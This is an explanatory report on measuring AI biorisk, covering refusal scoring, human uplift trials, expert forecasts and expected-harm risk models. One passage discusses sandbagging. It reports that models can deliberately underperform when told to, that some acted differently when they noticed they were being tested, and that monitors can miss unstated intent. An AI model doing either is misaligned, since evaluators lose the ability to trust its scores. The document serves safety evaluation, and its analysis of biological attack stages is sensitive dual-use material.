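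EleutherAI's public *Deep Ignorance* data collection includes the WMDP biology set with the likely shortcuts marked, so other evaluators can report both scores. Outsiders couldn't have done this audit on a private test. VCT's format gives some protection against shortcuts, because a model has to judge every statement instead of choosing the most plausible one. Careless wording could still reveal whether individual statements are true.

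### Three ways to score a refusal

Suppose a model refuses 35% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right. If the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, the score is 0.65 × 70%, or 45.5%. If the evaluator leaves them out, the score is 70%. OpenAI's rule of counting every refusal as a success would give 80.5%.

Counting refusals as failures shows roughly how much help a user would get from the model as released. Vals AI, a company that tests models, does this on BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's benchmark for analysing biological data. Counting refusals as successes gives the highest score the model could have achieved, which is the cautious choice for a rule-out test. Leaving refusals out gives an estimate in between, but it assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered.

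How refusals are scored can change which model looks stronger. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the pre-release GPT-5.5 answered almost every question and scored 64.7%. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions but scored higher than 64.7% on the rest, so it ranks ahead when refusals are left out. If refusals counted as failures, GPT-5.4 could score at most 65%, even with every other answer correct, and would very probably fall behind.

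Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the same test. On a 200-question test, a model that refused 90% would answer only 20 questions, and a score of 70% on those would have a margin of error of about ±20 points. SecureBio's charts draw results with many refusals in partly transparent markings and put a warning sign next to any model that refuses more than 90%. This is better than publishing a corrected score on its own, although a reader who sees only the number will miss the warning.

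Collecting more answers wouldn't solve the problem if the model refuses certain kinds of questions. When LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the model refused nearly all the tasks on the company's biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks. LatchBio found that the model refused some categories of tasks more often than others.

In the earlier example, the 35% of questions that the model refused might all be about dangerous pathogens. If the model could answer 40% of those, its true score on the whole test would be 59.5%. If it could answer 90%, its true score would be 77%. Leaving refusals out gives 70% in both cases. A safety evaluator would also lack the answers they most need, since a model's answers about routine methods are weak evidence of how well it can answer questions about pathogens.

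Refusals also affect the trend. If they count as wrong answers, scores can fall when a developer trains its next model to refuse more, even if the model's knowledge has increased. If evaluators leave refusals out, scores can rise just because the new model declines more of the hard questions.

### Refusals that still contain an answer

SecureBio's agentic tests show that a model can refuse a task and still help with it. On the most sensitive ABC-Bench task, the pre-release GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused in 23% of attempts, but it typically still submitted a partly correct answer. On one ABLE task, the model stated a refusal in every attempt, but it sometimes went on to suggest an alternative that met many of the original task's criteria.

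Scoring every such attempt as zero would understate how much help the user received, and leaving these attempts out would discard the evidence of that help. Grading what the model provided and recording the refusal separately is more informative. SecureBio partly does this by reporting both raw ABLE scores, which include credit earned after a refusal, and corrected scores, which exclude those attempts.

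### Why testers ask for versions without filters

A refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocks the question or answer. SecureBio records the two separately. OpenAI switched off its biological content filter for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, so all the refusals in that test came from the model.

Testers want this access so they can measure a model's capability separately from its safeguards. If a filter blocks the test, they learn that the filter works on those questions, but not what the model could do if the filter failed. The developer can't use the resulting score to decide how strong its safeguards need to be, because the safeguards have already lowered it.

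To track a trend in refusals, evaluators need to test every model with the same filter settings. SecureBio also ran BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts for checking whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the dangerous requests than GPT-5.4 did, but GPT-5.5 was tested with its filter off, while GPT-5.4's result included its filters. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such requests after release.

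Removing the filter may not be enough either, because GPT-5.5's many refusals on ABLE came from the model itself. A developer can train a version of the model that rarely refuses, usually called a helpful-only model. Its scores are closer to the model's actual ability, as long as the extra training hasn't damaged its other abilities.

### Underperforming on purpose

A model might also score low because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has confirmed that models, including open-weight models several generations old, can do this when told to. It has not found a model doing so unprompted. An automated monitor checked more than 2,700 transcripts from AISI's past tests and found no model openly reasoning about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, though, a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

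If the transcripts were a random sample and the monitor caught every case, finding none in 2,700 would mean the true rate was probably below about one in 900. But the monitor can miss cases, especially if a model doesn't write its intention down. AISI also found that detection became less accurate on a complex task with a larger model, partly because deliberate errors are hard to tell from unintentional ones.

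A surprisingly low score often has a more ordinary explanation, such as poor elicitation. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 on one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, below the older Claude Sonnet 3.7's 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating but suggested that part of the gap might come from prompts and settings designed mainly for the older model. Better elicitation would be the first thing to try, and would also reduce the risk of wrongly ruling out a dangerous capability.

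## Human trials and whether test scores predict real help

Trials with human participants measure uplift directly. In these trials, models have clearly helped people answer questions and write protocols, but the evidence that they help beginners do laboratory work is much weaker.

### Beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the developers'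 safety filters off.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA into plasmids, and producing a virus that can't reproduce on its own. The other two were pipetting accurately and measuring RNA. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used a model.

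Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four of the 77 with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results for single tasks come from Active Site's own summary of the trial.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
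| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture figures were 80% for the model group and 63% for the other group, a significant difference. That comparison is less reliable than the full one, because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups.

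Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. For the whole core sequence, the same method gave a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

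The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four. A group that starts well will therefore tend to lead at every later step too.

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the internet group's rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. The result is good evidence against the very large effect that the trial was designed to find, but the trial could easily have missed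 a smaller improvement that would still be worrying.

Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller or simpler. Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a basic genetic engineering task to 10 employees with no laboratory experience and found no significant difference between those who could use OpenAI's o1 and those who could not. Anthropic tested basic biology procedures in 2024 and found no evidence that Claude helped more than the internet alone, according to the Brazilian news report *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (Último Segundo, 2026).

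### Beginners answering test questions

Results were different for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. The study gave beginners questions and tasks from eight sources, including VCT, SecureBio's other written tests and ABC-Bench. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did the coding and longer design tasks. Most did one task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

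Zhang and colleagues found that beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or about 3.5 times as many correct answers. Their headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The gain is very large, and even the low end of the interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

On VCT, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, above the virologists' 22.2%. On the human pathogens test, they went from 10.4% to 41.3%, against 31.0% for experts. Experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, with 32.5% to the beginners' 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so part of the beginners' advantage may have come from extra time.

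Beginners with models often scored lower than the models alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the beginners' score. On LAB-Bench, the best model alone scored 60.5%, while beginners with models scored 42.2%. On VCT, the beginners scored less than two-thirds of the 43.8% that o3, one of the models available to them, scored when SecureBio tested it alone.

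The beginners may have trusted the models too little. Those who deferred to the models more tended to score better. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of participants with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A beginner who can't judge between two conflicting answers may well pick the worse one.

There were exceptions. On the human pathogens test, beginners with models matched the average model working alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, they scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. However, a few participants had found some of those questions online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that test early. On a long virology design task, models made no clear difference (53.4% with models and 58.2% without), perhaps because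 everyone received the key scientific paper at the start.

The study's design makes a large effect likely, because when the task is to answer a benchmark question and the model already knows the answer, the user only has to ask and pass it on. Ten people is also a small group for drawing conclusions about beginners in general. They received hourly pay with no reward for correct answers, so those with only a search engine had little reason to persist with expert-level questions. That could have lowered the internet-only scores and exaggerated the gain. The study does show that a model's high benchmark score carries over to an untrained person's written answers, but with a substantial loss.

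### Writing protocols and plans

AISI tested a task closer to laboratory work by asking non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group using only the internet. The interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The same odds ratio can describe very different success rates. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, odds 4.7 times as high would mean 34% of the model group did, more than triple the share. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, the figure for the model group would be 82%, an increase of about two-thirds.

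Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 covered planning more broadly, giving participants up to two days to draft a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. They used either the internet alone or Claude without its usual safeguards, and experts graded the plans. Último Segundo reports that people using the Claude 4 models scored higher and made fewer important errors. Claude Opus 4 raised the average score 2.53-fold, about half of Anthropic's 5-fold level of concern.

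In their review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg pointed out that this concern level was impossible to reach. The control group scored about 25%, so even perfect plans would have counted as only a 4-fold uplift, not 5-fold. The Claude Opus 4 group scored about 63%, roughly halfway between the control group's score and full marks. If the control group had scored 12%, the Claude group's plans would have counted as more than 5-fold uplift.

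Their objection is correct, and it applies to any threshold stated as a ratio of scores. Anthropic would have learned more from a threshold based on what the plans contained, such as the share with no fatal error. In any case, the company did not consider 2.53 reassuring enough to release the model without stronger safeguards.

Most of these trials involve beginners, although people with some training may gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. An early OpenAI trial of GPT-4 weakly supports this. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among 50 biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 points among 50 students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed how much models helped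 with cell culture, but everyone in their trial was close to a beginner.

### Whether hands-on skill is the real obstacle

Sceptics see the Active Site result as what they had predicted. They think the hard part of biology is the manual and visual skill people gain through practice, which text can't convey. Some of Hong and colleagues' observations fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like. Between the second week and the last, people with models came to think the models helped less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

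The results for single tasks fit it less well. Researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher. Models also appeared to help most with this task. They gave no visible benefit in molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty is in planning on a computer before laboratory work begins.

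Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, investigated the cloning failures for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set and a suitable method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having asked for the right ones, although many of the 56 had requested several fragments, some of them wrong. Because only 12 went on to succeed, that count suggested that the problem was in carrying out the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in the final attempt.

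They found that only 29 people in the model group had a workable plan. Of the 65 in that group who failed at cloning, 17 never requested materials, 31 went into the laboratory with an unworkable plan, and 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out. Among the 29 with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. That rate may overstate how often beginners in general would succeed with a workable plan, since people who chose correctly were probably also more careful at the bench. Even so, bad plans stopped nearly twice as many people as bad technique did, and the errors in those plans often came from the models' advice.

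In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that sceptics use "tacit knowledge" to describe skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn pipetting and sterile technique in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole protocol in the right order, and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition, each year.

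The Active Site trial is a better test of this argument than a student competition, where participants usually have teachers. Its results support only part of the argument. After about 150 hours without instruction, most participants could pipette accurately and keep cells alive, but very few could do everything in sequence. Basic skills seem to be a weak barrier, but combining them is still a considerable one, at least within eight weeks.

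Robots could also do some of the manual work, as in Liu and colleagues' DNA experiments, but few people outside well-funded laboratories have them.

### Laboratories, materials and motive

A person with both knowledge and skill would still need somewhere to work, the right materials and a way to cause harm with the result. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so its trial can't show how much these obstacles matter. History suggests they matter a lot. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which made enough of the nerve agent sarin to attack the Tokyo subway in 1995 but never worked out how to spread it effectively. The attack killed 14 people, and a better method of release could have killed hundreds or more.

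Motive may be an even greater obstacle, because very few people with the skills want to use them for an attack. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

The usual reply is that AI could give the skills to people who already have the motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this argument. The low rate of attacks by trained biologists doesn't refute it, because those biologists are a different group. Models could also help with logistics. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of weapons development is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most evaluations test.

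Both replies are plausible, but little evidence supports either. The planning trials cover logistics only on paper, and no trial can ethically measure how many people would misuse a skill once they had it. The infrastructure objection is therefore still a good reason to expect total risk to rise more slowly than scores on written tests, but it is no reason to think the risk is fixed.

### How a trial can understate or overstate the risk

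Participants in a trial may get less help from a model than a determined person would. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using AI. Of the people with models, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is often the best way to explain what has gone wrong in an experiment. Participants could work only during sessions, and the trial ended after eight weeks. A determined person might work for months and build or buy better tools around the model.

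Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. But people who were struggling probably asked more questions, which could hide a benefit from using the models more.

Trials also measure average effects, but the danger may come from a few unusually able people. In the internet group, about nine people produced the virus, and five of them also managed the cloning. Only one or two would have done both if success at the two tasks were unrelated. A small number of talented beginners therefore accounts for much of the success, and Active Site would need a far larger trial to measure how much models help them.

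Active Site also made the work easier than it would be in reality by supplying the laboratory and materials, splitting the workflow into separate tasks, simplifying the cloning and using a virus that is generally easier to make than influenza. These choices raised both groups' chances, so the results exaggerate what beginners can achieve, but the choices could have either raised or lowered the measured uplift. The rule against asking other people for help probably exaggerated uplift, because outside a trial, someone without a model might ask an experienced friend or post a question on a forum.

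### Why trials describe older models

The Active Site trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published an essay by one of the trial's authors on why such work is slow (METR, 2026). A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, including designing tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory.

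Benchmark scores have kept rising since then, and GPT-6 Astra's VCT score is 12 points higher than that of o3, one of the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst case from frontier models.

METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months and using benchmarks to check models released in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, but METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money. It acknowledges that the proposal doesn't suit releases that a company can't reverse if a trial later finds a problem, which would include open-weight models.

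No laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models has come out yet. The closest is a planning trial described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, and the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. This is a substantial gain for people who were already experts, but the trial again measured only written work.

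Researchers have also tested newer models on laboratory problems without human participants. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the cloning task, and that they handle badly written questions better. The team expects future trials to find more uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, including the ambiguous results that published figures tend to leave out. These tests are closer than multiple-choice questions to what a beginner would need help with, but they don't measure whether a user would show the model the right data and follow its advice correctly.

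### From a rising score to real help

The cloning results allow a rough estimate of the effect of better advice. If all 60 people in the model group who requested materials had received a correct plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, the same rate as among people who did have a workable plan, about 25 of the group's 77 members would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with the actual rates of 16% in the model group and 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably optimistic, for the reason given earlier. Once every plan is correct, success can rise further only if models get better at helping people at the bench.

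Uplift could therefore change very unevenly even while benchmark scores rise steadily. If a model keeps making one mistake that ruins the task, users fail however much it improves elsewhere. Many of them may suddenly succeed when a new model stops making that mistake. After that, uplift could level off until models improve at some other weak step.

The choice of benchmark matters for the same reason. In 2025, o3 outscored nearly all virologists on VCT, which leaves out general molecular biology, but AISI found that models of that period couldn't design a plasmid from start to finish. Many people in the trial failed because of a very similar weakness. This is a single case, and the match is easier to see in hindsight, but it suggests that evaluators should pay most attention to tests of the steps where models still fail.

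Nobody can yet translate a rise in test scores into an amount of uplift. The 12-point rise on VCT since o3 could mean a large increase in practical help for beginners or almost none, because only one sizeable laboratory trial exists, and at least two are needed to see how practical help changes with scores. Repeating the Active Site trial with the same tasks and newer models would provide the second result. The repeat would need more participants, or tasks that more beginners can finish, to avoid another result too uncertain to interpret.

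## Expert forecasts and risk models that link a score to a level of risk

Capability thresholds concern consequences in the world, so test scores, and even the results of human trials, must be converted into estimates of risk before they can be used to set one. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks how much more likely a major epidemic becomes if a model enables 10% more science graduates to make an influenza virus. The answer depends on how many of them would want to make one, how many the police would stop and whether the virus would spread, none of which can be measured by testing the model.

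*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that assessing AI's effect on biological risk with confidence requires both a sound account of how AI could raise that risk and a robust way to test the account. A formula that converts a test score directly into a level of risk would be ideal, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) considers this infeasible because the links between capability and harm are too complex. It relies on expert judgement instead. Evaluators can ask forecasters to estimate the overall risk, or ask experts to estimate its component probabilities and calculate the overall risk from those.

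### Asking forecasters for the overall risk

The largest of the expert forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists invited because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

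Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities and several safeguards. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on VCT by early 2026.

The superforecasters' median rose from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 essay that draws on the study. FRI describes the two groups' results as similar. Both groups expected the risk to rise, but the experts expected a fivefold increase, while the superforecasters expected it to less than double.

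Most participants thought AI would not match the top team on the VCT until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

The o3 result does not mean that the risk is now 1.5%. Forecasters who expected the milestone in the 2030s may have assumed that it would arrive along with other abilities, such as coaching a beginner through laboratory work, and o3 reached it without clear evidence of those. In a later FRI survey, which began after the o3 result, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The later survey had a different mix of participants, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a fivefold increase.

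The experts' answers also seem inconsistent. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but 1.5% if AI got a high VCT score. The first scenario should be more alarming, because it involves a real ability to make a virus, while the VCT tests only written answers. The difference may be noise, since each median comes from only 46 people, but it suggests that the experts did not distinguish finely between the scenarios.

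VCT is a convenient milestone because its clear score and human baseline make it easy to tell when a model has reached it, but the ability it tests isn't necessarily the one that matters most for risk.

FRI also asked about two safeguards together. The first required the leading models' parameters to be kept private and added measures against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The second legally required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. With both in place, the experts' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the added risk. This result is encouraging, but it depends on keeping the leading models' parameters private. That condition isn't met, because open-weight models already come close to the best closed ones on routine molecular biology questions.

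### How accurate the forecasters were

FRI has checked forecasts about the Active Site laboratory trial, though nobody can yet check forecasts about 2028. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks. The table shows the median predictions.

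| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected models to help, and the virologists made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard routine techniques are for a beginner. Parry and colleagues caution against firm conclusions about who forecasts better because each group had so few people.

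Across the two FRI studies, forecasters underestimated how quickly test scores would rise and overestimated how much practical help models would give beginners. These errors suggest that forecasters had assumed too close a connection between scoring well on a test and helping someone in a laboratory.

The choice of forecasters also affects the estimate. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier FRI tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than experts did. An exception was catastrophe from natural pathogens, which superforecasters put at 1% and experts at 0.85%. The superforecasters' better record on the Active Site trial is a weak reason to prefer their lower figures, because predicting a trial is very different from predicting a rare disaster.

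Individuals differed far more than the groups did. In the survey about the trial, the median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the 2028 risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range also narrowed, but some of this agreement may be conformity, because they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results.

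Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. The median risk estimate for that case was 0.7%, so the forecasters expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to only slightly more than double the risk.

One reason could be that "human-caused" outbreaks included laboratory accidents, which better advice for beginners would hardly affect. If accidents made up 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3%, a fivefold increase in the other 0.1 points would bring the total to 0.7%. There is no evidence that the forecasters reasoned this way, but their baseline is a poor measure of deliberate attacks because it includes accidents.

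### Multiplying probability by harm

A risk model makes each assumption visible. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, want to put different companies' thresholds on a common scale, and choose expected harm as the unit. For each path to harm,

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The harm added by AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all paths.

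An attempt has to get through several stages, so P is the product of the probabilities of succeeding at each stage, given success at all the earlier ones.

The following example uses invented numbers and three stages: planning, laboratory work and release. Beginners make two attempts a year, with a 1% chance of success at the laboratory stage. Trained teams make one attempt every ten years, with a 20% chance at that stage. Both groups have a 10% chance at the release stage, and every attempt that succeeds at all three stages kills 100,000 people. The AI model affects only planning, and experts have estimated the size of this effect for two ranges of scores on an imaginary test.

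| Model's test score | Planning success, beginners | Planning success, teams | Expected deaths a year, beginners | Expected deaths a year, teams | Deaths added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20% | 80% | 40 | 160 | – |
| 20% to 40% | 50% | 85% | 100 | 170 | 70 |
| Above 40% | 80% | 90% | 160 | 180 | 140 |

The first figure for beginners is 2 × 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 100,000, or 40 deaths a year. If a government would accept at most 100 added deaths a year, the capability threshold would be a score of 40%. This calculation links a test score to a level of risk, but the threshold depends as much on the invented probabilities and the government's limit as on the test.

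Anterola and colleagues also adjust the harm for how people can access the model. The multiplier is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's public service, usually lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if the weights are open. If the strongest model were restricted to vetted customers and this gave a multiplier of 0.1, the model would add 14 deaths a year and stay below the limit. With open weights and a multiplier of 2, it would add 280.

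Some stages can succeed by more than one route, and a model that includes only one understates the risk. If the release stage had a second, independent route with a 5% chance of success, the stage's overall chance would rise from 10% to 14.5% (1 − 0.90 × 0.95), and every figure for expected deaths would rise by 45%.

### When better planning stops mattering

In the example, improving beginners' planning from 80% to the maximum of 100% would raise the number of deaths they are expected to cause from 160 to 200. Doubling their laboratory success from 1% to 2% would raise it to 320. Anterola and colleagues argue on similar grounds that further gains in written advice may add little risk while the physical and hands-on stages remain difficult.

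The argument holds only when planning is already likely to succeed. Raising planning success from 20% to 80% quadrupled the expected deaths caused by beginners, even though the laboratory stage was no easier. The total remains small in absolute terms, but the increase would be large under a policy based on the ratio.

Anterola and colleagues propose a draft rule for biology that would require a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) but would not trigger action on that score alone. A computer would repeatedly draw a probability for each stage of an attack from the range experts consider plausible and calculate how much AI raises the chance of success. The rule would require action only if this increase exceeded a set ratio, such as twofold, at the 90th percentile of the simulations and came from the stages that currently hold attackers back.

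They also warn that the difficult stages may become easier, since laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design could turn some physical problems into information problems.

### Why the biology model has no agreed numbers

Nobody can apply the rule yet. Anterola and colleagues conclude that no defensible number exists for biology, because the modern record contains almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks. Nobody has observed an attempt succeed at every stage, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can refine their estimates, but they have no record of outcomes to check them against.

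If beginners' chance of success at the laboratory stage were 0.1% instead of 1%, the strongest model would add 32 deaths a year instead of 140, which is well below the government's limit. If the chance were 10%, the model would add 1,220 deaths a year, or 12 times the limit.

The tests are also inadequate. Anterola and colleagues want an indicator on which scores can still rise, that outsiders have validated and that covers the whole path to harm. VCT meets the first two conditions but covers only one stage of that path. Anthropic's trials with experts cover more stages, but outsiders can't repeat them. In cybersecurity, by contrast, evaluators can count how often a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, so Anterola and colleagues could propose a trigger there.

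Righetti estimates six inputs to a risk model for biological attacks by individuals or very small groups. They include the number of people with different kinds of training, the share who would try to make a virus and the chance that a release would become an epidemic. He bases the estimates on case studies, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and a forecasting survey.

One risk estimate covers a future AI model that enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps people write satisfactory attack plans. Without new safeguards, the estimated annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

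The intervals overlap so much that the top of the baseline interval is above the central estimate with AI. The ratio between the two central estimates is probably more reliable than either estimate, because many of the same uncertain inputs affect both. That ratio is about seven for Righetti and six for the reviewers. Their agreement is weak confirmation, since the reviewers were responding to his model and may have anchored on his figures.

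The starting condition, a gain of 10 percentage points in beginners' success, is also hard to meet, since the Active Site trial found no significant gain.

### Who should supply the estimates

Few people understand both biological weapons and AI, and consulting them is expensive. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a structured procedure to reduce overconfidence, in which each expert gives a best guess and an interval. It also tries using language models to simulate experts. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, some participants were concerned that nobody has properly validated this approach. Others found it promising that simulated experts' estimates had correlated closely with those of human experts or with known results.

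Agreement with human experts is the weaker of those two checks, because a simulated virologist that matched the real ones would have repeated their large error about the Active Site trial.

Some analysts avoid numbers. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) assesses whether ESM3, an AI model for biology, would make each of seven steps towards an attack easier. It rates each outcome as "likely", a "realistic possibility" or "unlikely", to avoid making uncertain judgements look objective. These ratings better reflect how little anyone knows, but they can't show how small changes at several steps combine. A numerical model with wide intervals is more useful for that, provided readers look at the intervals.

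### Setting a limit despite the uncertainty

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that estimates for rare catastrophes may suggest a very broad range instead of a clear line. They still want developers and governments to set "good, not perfect" thresholds before harm occurs. They recommend comparing the risk with an appropriate base case, such as the risk without the model, and judging an outcome's likelihood and severity together. They also recommend adding qualitative evidence, consulting people outside the companies and leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates.

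In the invented example, the uncertainty about laboratory success was tenfold in each direction. A tenfold margin of safety would lower the limit from 100 added deaths to 10, and even the weaker model, which adds 70, would need stronger safeguards. That may be right for a catastrophe on this scale, but it would also affect many models that are harmless in practice. Raman and colleagues therefore have good reason to want a wide group to set the limit, because the choice depends on how much risk and burden people are willing to accept, as well as on evidence.

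### Forecasting when models will cross a threshold

In 2025, *AI and Biological Risk* judged that models could already help experts acquire and use known biological weapons. Its median forecasts were that models would substantially help novices with known threats by late 2025, and experts developing novel threats by late 2026. It forecast that models would help novices with novel threats in early 2028.

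The forecast for novices relied mainly on developers' statements. OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices, and Anthropic could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4. A year later, the forecast was right about written help but remains unconfirmed for practical help, because the only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

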